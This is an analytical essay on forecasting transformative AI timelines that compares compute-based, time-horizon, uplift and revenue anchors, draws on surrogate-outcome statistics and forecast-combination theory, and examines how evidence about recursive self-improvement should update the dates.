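Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model keeps the brain-based compute requirement of the biological anchors report and adds a link between compute and the share of research that AI can do. It divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, each of which AI can do once effective compute reaches a certain level. The forecaster chooses how much effective compute AI would need to do all of the tasks, and how much less it would need to do 20% of them. As AI takes over tasks, research speeds up, effective compute grows faster, and AI takes over the next tasks sooner. Improvements also get harder to find over time, which slows this growth.

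Suppose the gap between 20% and 100% is a factor of 10,000 in effective compute. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year and crosses the gap in 3.4 years. If automation doubles the growth rate halfway across, the crossing takes 2.6 years.

Astral Codex Ten reports that adding this feedback moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and AI companies' spending plans, and found that compute and algorithms had both improved faster than Davidson assumed. With newer data, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, Epoch AI's model, has a similar chain from compute to automated tasks and also lets the extra output pay for more chips. With median settings, it gives 2034.

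Better data on the quantities with steady trends moved Davidson's forecast date by about a decade. The link between compute and the share of research tasks that AI could do was still a guess, because in 2023 nobody had measured that share at several levels of compute.

### How the AI Futures Model sets its requirement

The AI Futures Model uses the performance of recent systems to fit its links. It first projects a leading lab's computing power, staff and software progress, which it combines into effective compute. It then models ECI as a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute. The line passed through a score of 161 in August 2026 and rose 15 points a year. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, each tenfold increase adds about 13 points.

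The remaining unknown is how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Lifland and colleagues now have three ways to set it. With the time-horizon anchor, the forecaster chooses a task length, and the model calculates the effective compute at which AI's time horizon reaches that length. The revenue anchor works the same way, except that the forecaster chooses the revenue the leading company would have when the Automated Coder arrives.

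The uplift anchor is less direct. The model has a formula for how human coders and AI agents combine, with three free settings. One sets today's uplift, another describes whether coding tasks become automatable all at once or leave a long tail of difficult ones, and the third is the capability level at which AI can do every task. Today's uplift and the doubling time of uplift minus 1 largely determine these settings, so a forecaster who supplies both can use the model to calculate the capability level for an Automated Coder.

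This anchor also shows how a steady trend can correct a noisy one. The forecasters adjusted Anthropic's survey figures for the unusual strength of Claude Mythos Preview by replacing the actual date with the date a model that good would have appeared if the company's long-term capability trend had held. Uplift minus 1 doubled 3.6 times between the surveys, and with this adjustment those doublings took about twelve and a half months instead of seven.

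The table simplifies the three calculations by assuming constant growth rates, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year. The horizon and uplift thresholds are Kokotajlo's. The revenue threshold is only an illustration, and the revenue growth rate is the middle of the range the forecasters use.

| Anchor | Present value | Threshold | Growth | Wait | Effective compute needed, relative to today |
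|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | 8 hours | 1 work year | Doubling every 4 months | 32 months | 1,400× |
| Coding uplift | 2× | 20× | Uplift minus 1 doubling every 5 months | 21 months | 120× |
| Leading company's revenue | $65 billion | $1 trillion | 6× a year | 18 months | 60× |

The requirements differ by a factor of more than 20, or about 14 months of growth. The gap is smaller in the full model, because the time horizon's doublings get shorter and the horizon anchor needs less compute. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same date, since he had chosen his inputs without working out the results. But all three rely on the same projection of effective compute, so an error in it would shift all three dates together.

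After the Automated Coder, the model tracks research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments. Faster coding helps less and less because the lab runs out of chips for experiments. Progress then depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste on tasks with checkable answers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts. After seeing this work, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast research taste improves.

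Changes to the links have moved the group's forecasts as much as new data have. Its April 2025 model, with median settings, forecast full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028. The December 2025 model forecast it in 2032, mainly because the group had changed how it modeled AI's effect on research.

### When a chain of predictions is sound

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. Finding out whether a drug prevents deaths may take years, so they measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, and infer the effect on deaths. They call the early measurement a surrogate outcome.

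The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed how badly this can fail. Doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. Many prescribed the drugs for that reason. Among patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, the trial randomly assigned 755 to continue with the drug and 743 to take a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs died, against 26 on the placebo.

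Extra heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs reduced them. But the drugs apparently also provoked fatal rhythms, and counting extra beats did not reveal that risk.

In 1989, as the trial's first results came out, the statistician Ross Prentice published a criterion that rules out such cases. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate outcome, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the final outcome:

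P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

In an AI forecast, growth in compute takes the place of the treatment, and the capability score or time horizon that of the surrogate. The chain is sound if compute and everything else labs do affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Pretraining loss fails this test because reinforcement learning improves models in ways that loss does not measure.

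A capability index covers both stages of training, so it should do better, but it could fail in a similar way. Suppose one lab gains ten points on the index by training on mathematics problems and another gains ten by training agents to manage long jobs. The second lab's engineers would probably get more help from their models, but a forecaster who knew only the scores would predict the same uplift at both labs.

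Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a partial remedy in their 2019 paper on the surrogate index. They combine many short-term outcomes into one prediction, because several measurements together are more likely to capture all the ways a treatment works. When they tested this on a job-training programme in California, employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years.

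Their method also requires the early measurements to have the same relation to the final outcome in the old data as in the new case. For job training, that is plausible if the local labour market has not changed much. It is more doubtful for AI, because forecasters fit their links to a period in which people did most of the research and then apply them to a period in which AI does most of it.

Researchers can also check a medical surrogate across many separate trials, whereas AI has only one history. Comparing labs would help a little. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published uplift at each capability score, forecasters could see whether the same score corresponded to the same uplift at all three labs.

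### How errors add up

Even a sound link adds error of its own. Let x be the steady quantity, measured from the average of the data used to fit the link, and let b be how much the logarithm of the close quantity y rises for each unit of x. Leaving aside the small error in the overall height of the fitted line, the variance of the prediction is roughly

Var(ln y) ≈ b² × Var(x) + x² × Var(b) + σ²

The first term comes from misjudging the future value of the steady quantity, and the second from misjudging the slope of the link. The last, σ², is the scatter of individual models around the line. Because of the factor x², the effect of an error in the slope is small near the old data but grows quickly beyond them.

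Suppose the conversion from ECI to time horizon, five ECI points per doubling, is uncertain by 20%. Over 32 months, that alone gives the forecast date a typical error of 6.4 months. An error of one point a year in the growth of ECI adds about two months, and scatter of a factor of 1.5 between models adds a little over two. Combined, the three errors come to about seven months. Extending METR's own horizon trend over the same eight doublings gives a typical error of about three months, based on the published interval for the doubling time, which is probably too narrow. If nothing changes along the way, going through ECI therefore adds error and little information.

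Longer chains are less accurate. Three links that are each wrong by a typical factor of 1.5 are together wrong by a factor of about 2 if the errors are independent, and by 3.4 if they all point the same way. In AI they could easily point the same way, because most of the data come from tasks that a computer can check.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters use judgement to widen their ranges. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland had also moved his forecast from the first model's December 2028 to 2030, to allow for errors he could not identify in advance. He later thought his date had been the better one.

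### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

A forecaster can test the chain by comparing the horizon it predicts with what AI achieves in real research. OpenAI and Google have published how often their AI systems complete internal tasks of different lengths. From these data, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Converting the models' ECI scores into METR horizons gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

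The link from METR's benchmark to the company fails, but the link from the index to the benchmark seems sound. Todd used Anthropic's index in the same way and estimated that the best models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is close to the work week that METR's November tests found for GPT-6 Astra.

If the gap stays 33-fold, it delays the forecast by five doublings, or about 20 months at four months each. A 41-fold gap delays it by 21 months. If the gap is widening, the real horizon is growing more slowly than the benchmark horizon, and no fixed delay can correct the forecast. Naam argues that it is widening. He finds that OpenAI's real horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario implied.

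The table shows how long it would take to reach an 80% horizon of one work year. The slower growth rate in the last row is an illustration, not Naam's estimate.

| Assumption | Present 80% horizon | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark carries over fully | 8.8 hours | 4 months | 31 months |
| Gap of 33 shrinks to 3.3 after allowing for expert speed | 2 hours 40 minutes | 4 months | 38 months |
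| Constant gap of 33 | 16 minutes | 4 months | 51 months |
| Gap of 33, and widening | 16 minutes | 8 months | 103 months |

Naam raised OpenAI's reported figure to allow for researchers sometimes giving AI ambiguous or impossible tasks and for its tools sometimes failing. He says other reasonable adjustments would not change his conclusions much. If specialists are ten times faster than the programmers METR timed, nine minutes of a Google researcher's time corresponds to 90 minutes on METR's scale, and the gap falls to about 3 at OpenAI and 4 at Google.

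That would bring Naam's result close to an earlier estimate in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. It put horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and found no sign that the gap was growing fast. But on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, horizons at 50% success were about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, when Redwood Research had expected about four times. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which tasks a company gives to AI.

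OpenAI's own figures are similarly uneven. In October 2026 its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, the change in the mix of tasks will hold down the average success rate and could make the gap appear to widen.

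The claim of slower growth also depends on the success rate. Between March and October, OpenAI's estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's logistic curve to just those two bands puts the 50% horizon at about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. This is a doubling every five months, close to the benchmark's pace.

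The same curves put the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 17 minutes in October, so it hardly moved. The October figure is close to Naam's 16 minutes. But the calculation extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes, and changing a single March success rate by one percentage point can put that month's 80% horizon anywhere between 9 and 18 minutes. Naam's estimate is firmer because he had success rates for more task lengths. Still, AI at OpenAI seems to be improving quickly at finishing long tasks some of the time and slowly at finishing short tasks reliably.

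Which of the two matters more for an Automated Coder depends on how much work it takes to catch failures. A 50% success rate on long tasks is very useful if another agent can easily catch failed attempts, but it may save no time if a person has to read every attempt.

A forecaster also has to avoid counting the gap between benchmark tasks and real work twice. Kokotajlo's one-year threshold is for tasks like METR's, and *AI 2027* already predicted that real work would be harder than the benchmark. If he set the threshold high partly for that reason, adding another 20 months would count the gap twice. If he assumed that benchmark performance would carry over fully to real work, the delay belongs in the forecast. He would have to say how much of the one-year threshold was meant to allow for messier work.

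### From capability to revenue

The AI Futures Model's revenue anchor extrapolates a fitted relation in which revenue grows tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Because the anchor ties revenue to capability instead of time, the forecast can account for slower data-centre growth or for AI speeding up research.

Lifland and colleagues discount the link for several reasons. Revenue also depends on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers and on its profit margin on that service. Both affect revenue without going through capability, which is the surrogate in Prentice's terms. Even if both stayed constant, revenue might not grow exponentially with ECI. If ECI rises 15 points a year, the link implies tenfold annual revenue growth, so their assumption of 5 to 7× is already a large discount.

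Between the end of July and the end of October 2026, growth of 15 points a year would add 3.75 points, which the fitted link converts into a rise in Anthropic's run rate from $65 billion to about $116 billion. The run rate reached $81 billion, which was also below the $102 billion implied by the discounted forecast of 6× growth a year. Three months is a short test, and capability may still have risen as expected, but the link was already overpredicting revenue just after the forecasters had fitted it.

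### When AI speeds up its own trend

When forecasters link compute growth to research automation, the outcome changes the trend they started from, because AI that speeds up research also makes effective compute grow faster. Medical surrogates usually lack this feedback. A trend fitted to earlier years contains little of the feedback, so forecasters can't use it to work out the speed of takeoff, however precisely they measure it.

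*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Ȧ is the rate at which A improves, and C is AI capability. By one simple measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year.

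Efficiency affects its own improvement in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, which gives the elasticity ε(Ȧ,A). Better algorithms also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of that route is the product of its two steps. With human labour and compute held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

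Suppose that 1% more efficiency makes improvement 0.3% faster through past discoveries alone, and also raises capability by 0.5%. The loop then accelerates only if 1% more capability makes improvement more than 1.4% faster, because the total speedup from 1% more efficiency must exceed 1%. If the total is exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1%, growth slows down unless people add more researchers or chips.

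The historical record does little to distinguish these cases. The table compares three values of the total elasticity, assuming that algorithmic efficiency currently grows threefold a year with other inputs fixed.

| Total elasticity | Time to double efficiency | Time to multiply it by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.1 months | 13.6 years |
| 1.0 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.2 | 7.1 months | 3.4 years |

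After the first doubling, the slowest and fastest cases are only a month apart. A forecaster would need unusually good data to notice the difference, yet the time to reach a thousandfold gain differs by a factor of four. With an elasticity of 1.2, efficiency would become infinite after four and a half years, which is impossible. The elasticity would have to fall before then, as AI ran short of chips, data or tasks that people no longer needed to do.

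Cunningham and colleagues point out that automating all AI research would not guarantee acceleration either. If each improvement is enough harder to find than the last, fully automated research still slows down. By contrast, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

They estimate the current strength of the loop as the increase in AI research productivity from one more ECI point. In their model, progress accelerates by itself only if each point raises productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of their own uplift since coding agents arrived suggest about 9%, and the figure has been rising. With ECI rising 14 points a year, research becomes 3.3 times as productive each year at 9% a point, and 7 times as productive at 15%. The 9% estimate may be too high, because earlier surveys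 suggest that engineers overestimate their own uplift.

Kokotajlo's uplift trend would produce a rising return. If uplift minus 1 doubles every five months while ECI rises 14 points a year, one more point raises uplift by 6% when uplift is 2×, by 9% when it is 4×, and by 12% when it is 20×. The return rises because AI's contribution starts as a small part of the total and becomes nearly all of it. On these inputs the return never reaches 15%, and the figures are for coding uplift, which speeds up research by less. Acceleration would have to come from a shorter doubling time or from AI taking over other parts of research.

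In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the first condition requires it to be only 1.7 times stronger (15% rather than 9%). Both analyses date from September 2026 and conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but they imply very different amounts of warning. If the return per point doubled, the first condition would be met easily and Naam's would still be far off. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing so too.

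Another estimate comes from OpenAI, which asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If the agents are worth exactly that, they make the remaining people 1.67 times as productive. The median answer to a separate question about computing power was 30%. In Greenblatt's formula, the headcount answer implies software progress 1.32 times as fast, and the computing answer 1.17 times. Consistent answers would have implied the same speed-up, so these are only a rough guide.

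These speed-ups are smaller than the one METR inferred at Anthropic in November. Lifland and colleagues read METR's assessment as an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7×. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. In response, they kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7× figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2× in May makes the forecast later, because it implies that progress was growing less steeply.

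Selecting histories this way assumes that the model's structure is right and only its settings were off. But an event to which the model gave a 4% chance is also a reason to doubt the structure. Suppose a forecaster had thought there was a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 50% chance of a surprise like this if it was. After the surprise, the 10% should rise to at least 58%. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no strong conclusion.

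They also ran simpler extrapolations. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation gives late 2027. Extending self-reported labour uplift gives mid-2028. None of these includes further speed-up from automation, so errors in modelling the feedback loop affect them less, but most depend on the same few months of data from Anthropic.

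Feedback can also distort a link fitted to recent data. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model assumed that AI was not yet speeding up progress. Suppose progress is really 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the time horizon doubles every four months. A modeller who ignores the speed-up underestimates the effective compute behind each doubling by a sixth. If the modeller then includes the speed-up in the forecast, horizons double every 3.3 months, and a forecast of eight doublings comes out five months too early. The August update fixed this and also added the time needed to train a new model before a better algorithm can help, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

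The last link is from automated AI research to AI that can do everything else. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-forecasters give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only research on AI. People with long timelines often accept that AI could automate AI research, but expect a lack of data from other fields to hold it up afterwards. METR's report should not change their minds about that.

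Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to optimise AI, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones doing so.

Time horizons vary widely outside software. METR found that they were about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires AI to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of poor perception. If time horizons for such work also double every four months, as they do for software, it is 21 to 27 months behind. Physical work may be even further behind. METR puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, but one measurement isn't enough to estimate a growth rate.

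## How much weight each quantity should get

A forecaster who follows several of these quantities gets several dates and has to decide how much to trust each one. Past forecasts provide some guidance, and statisticians have a formula for weighting forecasts when they know the typical errors.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts based on the brain's computing power have the longest record. Moravec estimated that the brain does about 10^13 operations a second and expected computers to match it by 2010. Supercomputers passed that figure by 2002, but human-level machines did not follow. His forecast of the growth in computing power was right, even a little cautious, but he was wrong about the level at which human-level machines would arrive.

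Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, also reasoned from the growth of computing power. In 2011 he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His median and Kurzweil's 2029 are both close to the dates many forecasters now give. If they prove right, that will be weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because Moravec used the same kind of trend and moved his date by thirty years. Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra's biological anchors report with getting most of its difficult premises right, but judges its date about twenty years too late. Cotra had also moved her date, to 2040, by 2022.

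Forecasters have also gone wrong by expecting steady trends to flatten too soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects examples. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same for solar installations, but both trends continued. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's time horizons and predicted a slowdown. The next model's time horizon was well above their forecast. Every exponential trend ends eventually, but these forecasters had no good evidence that the end was near.

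The best comparison between kinds of quantity comes from an AI Digest survey, analysed by Epoch AI, that asked 421 people at the end of 2024 to forecast AI progress during 2025. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The last column of the table below converts each forecast's error into months at the actual pace of progress. For benchmarks scored in percentages, the conversion uses the odds of success.

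| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Result | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1 month too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 5 months too fast |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 6 months too slow |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 3 months too slow |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | None |
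| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 5 months too slow |

Epoch AI concluded that respondents had been mostly right about benchmarks and badly wrong about revenue, which they underestimated by almost half. Measured in months, the revenue error is no larger than the errors on two of the five benchmarks. It looks worse as a percentage because revenue was growing 4.8-fold a year. The SWE-bench error would be about a year if measured from the 71.7% that OpenAI's o3 scored soon after the survey opened.

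Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. But many of them expected revenue to grow two- or threefold a year, and even threefold growth from the correct figure gives only $19 billion. The respondents had unusually high expectations of AI, and they still underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

A good benchmark forecast also reveals little about someone's judgement of timelines, because people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. In the survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

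### Two forecasts that changed within months

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent faster trend was real, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, half of her median with ten months left. In March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by December.

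Her January forecast looks better in light of later evidence. METR's November tests gave GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about 40 hours, which was her 80th percentile. That is 1.7 times her first median, while her revised guess was 2.5 times higher. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon in early September would reach 100 hours in late January 2027. The November tests use different tasks, so they don't cleanly resolve either forecast. Still, her January forecast was too low, and her revision, made after a measurement with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, seems to have been somewhat too high.

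The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, shows something similar for coding uplift and the related speed-up of AI research. When its authors compared it with events in early 2026, they judged that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but that uplift was progressing at only 17%. Benchmarks and data-centre construction moved much faster than uplift, and revenue was ahead of schedule. The scenario had the leading company earning $55 billion a year during 2026, and Anthropic passed $65 billion by the end of July.

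The 17% figure is easy to misread because it depends on the estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point. Kokotajlo explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that his group had since lowered that estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the scenario had uplift minus 1 doubling from 0.30 to 0.60, and the group now thinks it doubled from 0.175 to 0.35. Growth would match the scenario exactly, but uplift minus 1 would be only 0.05 above the original starting estimate of 0.30, which is 17% of the predicted rise of 0.30.

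By August the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. In November, Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's assessment of Anthropic as putting AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Within a year, estimates of how much AI speeds up research had gone from furthest behind the scenario, among the quantities compared, to one of the furthest ahead. Real progress explains some of that change, but a large part must come from the difficulty of measuring the speedup. The scenario's revenue figures did not need this kind of revision.

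### The formula for combining two forecasts

In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger asked how to weight two forecasts of the same thing. They had forecasts of airline passenger numbers in mind. Suppose the two forecasts have typical errors σ1 and σ2, neither is biased, and their errors have correlation ρ. If a forecaster gives the first a weight w and the second 1 − w, the combined error has variance

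w²σ1² + (1 − w)²σ2² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ1σ2

The weight that makes this smallest is

w1 = (σ2² − ρσ1σ2) / (σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2)

Suppose a forecast from a distant quantity such as training compute has a typical error of 3 years, and one from a close quantity has a typical error of 1.5 years. If the errors are independent, the distant forecast gets a weight of 2.25 / 11.25, or 0.2. The combined forecast has a typical error of 1.34 years, slightly less than the close forecast's 1.5 years.

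If the correlation is 0.5, the numerator is 2.25 − 2.25, so the distant forecast gets no weight. At that correlation, its error behaves like the close forecast's error plus extra noise. At higher correlations its weight is negative. At 0.8, for example, it is −0.33, so the best combination moves away from the distant forecast. Few people would use a negative weight based on a correlation they had guessed.

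Forecasts of AI milestones probably have highly correlated errors. A shortage of chips, a new training method or a government pause would move the dates forecast from compute, time horizons and uplift in the same direction. A distant quantity should therefore get less weight in the average than it would based on its typical error alone.

### Why equal weights often win

In practice, a simple average of forecasts often beats an average weighted by past errors. Robert Clemen found this pattern in a 1989 review of about 200 studies of combined forecasts. James Stock and Mark Watson later named it the forecast combination puzzle.

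The usual explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the errors and their correlation, and do it badly. For example, two forecasts might have typical errors of 2 and 1.5 years and a correlation of 0.5. The best weight for the worse one is then 0.23, which gives a combined error of 1.44 years. Equal weights give 1.52 years, so knowing the errors and correlation exactly would reduce the error by only about a month. A weight estimated from a few past cases can easily be further from 0.23 than 0.5 is. If the errors are normally distributed, a forecaster needs about eleven past cases before the estimated weight does better than equal weights on average.

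No Automated Coder has arrived yet, so forecasters of transformative AI have no past cases for checking which method dates it best, and their weights have to come from arguments about the methods. Equal weights are therefore a sensible starting point for methods of roughly similar quality, but not for methods as different as the first pair above. For that pair, equal weights with a correlation of 0.5 give a typical error of almost 2 years, which is worse than using the close forecast alone. So a forecaster should drop methods that are clearly much worse and average the rest, unless there is a strong reason to favour one.

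### The August 2026 mixture

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project had three anchors to set the requirement for an Automated Coder, based on time horizon, uplift and revenue. Each forecaster chose their own weights for the anchors, and the model mixed the resulting forecasts accordingly.

The group gave the most weight to uplift, partly because its threshold is the clearest of the three. Uplift minus 1 also seems closer to exponential growth, relative to effective compute, than the time horizon does, so the forecast depends less on how the curve bends. Time horizons, however, are easier to measure than uplift and reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does.

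These are good reasons, but they concern the threshold and the shape of the curve. The largest error in an uplift forecast comes from the estimate of current uplift, which the choice of anchor cannot fix. METR has cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Halstead also suggested that the models' poor judgement and unreliable conduct could become the main obstacle to an Automated Coder. If judgement and reliability improve more slowly than technical skill, the uplift trend would slow just as forecasters were relying on it.

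The choice of weights hardly mattered for Kokotajlo. In the simplified calculation with constant growth, his inputs give waits of 32 months from the time horizon, 21 from uplift and 18 from revenue. Equal weights give 24 months, and putting half the weight on uplift and a quarter on each of the others gives 23. The weights matter more with Lifland's horizon threshold of 125 years, which lengthens the wait from the time horizon to about 60 months. Equal weights then give 33 months, half on uplift gives 30, and uplift alone gives 21.

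Bates and Granger average forecasts as noisy readings of one date, so their errors partly cancel. A mixture instead treats the forecasts as rival accounts, each with some chance of being right, so their errors don't cancel. With independent errors of 3 and 1.5 years and a weight of 0.2 on the first, averaging gives a typical error of 1.34 years, while a mixture centred on the same date gives 1.9. The wider range is safer when nobody knows which method is sound.

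### Did the three methods agree independently?

Kokotajlo wrote that the three methods had given "basically the same answer, independently", and the agreement made him slightly more confident than the model.

The methods have too much in common for that. They share a projection of effective compute, and one person chose the thresholds they depend on. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder around 2028 may find a threshold plausible partly because it fits that date, even without doing any arithmetic. The group acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and said they had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs. But Lifland looked at the results of the simplified uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

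The correlation determines how much three methods are worth. If each has a typical error σ and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has a typical error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/3)

The table uses an assumed error of two years for each method. Its last column gives the chance that all three dates fall within six months of one another.

| Correlation | Typical error of the average | Equivalent number of independent methods | Chance of agreeing within six months |
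|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 years | 3 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1.63 years | 1.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 1.86 years | 1.15 | 8% |

If the methods were independent and as inaccurate as most people think, they would be unlikely to agree closely. Agreement is more likely the more correlated their errors are, so it is partly evidence that the methods share their errors, in which case it should not make anyone much more confident. All three methods could instead have errors smaller than two years, but nothing in their record so far supports that.

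Kokotajlo counted the comparison with *AI 2027* as a fourth method. If events move at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. He moved his date only one month earlier because of this comparison, which seems about right because it reuses uplift, revenue and benchmarks, and he helped write the scenario.

### The November 2026 update

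Three months later the group used evidence very differently. It kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7× acceleration it had inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those histories was February 2027, although in August a pace that fast had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of the model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo had earlier forecast a 50% chance before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

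The simple extrapolations gave later dates.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Model histories that match a 1.7× acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight line through recent research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

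The two dates for uplift per ECI point depend on the starting assumption. The group gets July if it assumes AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, and December if it assumes Anthropic's staff reports are accurate.

The filtered date is so early partly because, in the median surviving history, AI already matched the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Other evidence on this is mixed. Claude Opus 5 had equalled experts on P-Zero's checkable tasks. But *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and thought they were better than AI at choosing research directions. One pretraining researcher was not at all sure this advantage would last.

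Filtering also treats the measurement as exact, but METR's own range for the acceleration from AI runs from about 1.24× to 2.6×. To account for that uncertainty, a forecaster would weight the model and the measurement by their precision, using the formula for independent errors. Suppose the model's forecast for November was 1.2×, with a 4% chance of 1.7× or more, and that METR's range contains the true value 80% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, the measurement then gets a weight of about a third, and the combined estimate is 1.34×.

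A forecaster might also trust the model less after such a surprise. The table shows the combined estimate under different degrees of trust.

| | METR's range as given | METR's range twice as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Model's uncertainty as published | 1.34× | 1.25× |
| Model's uncertainty doubled | 1.51× | 1.34× |

The 1.2× for the model's expectation is a guess, but no reasonable value would raise the combined estimate to 1.7×. Filtering on 1.7× therefore gives one measurement all the weight. Lifland and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, closer to the simple extrapolations, and did not simply adopt February 2027 as their forecast.

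### Is one redacted report enough for so large a change?

The main argument for a large update is that METR's estimate changed little under many checks. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that METR changed the statistical method, swapped benchmarks and left out particular models, and almost every version still showed progress about twice as fast. Tadepalli tested the result with public data, expecting to weaken it. He became convinced that the speed-up was real, though he attributes less of it to AI.

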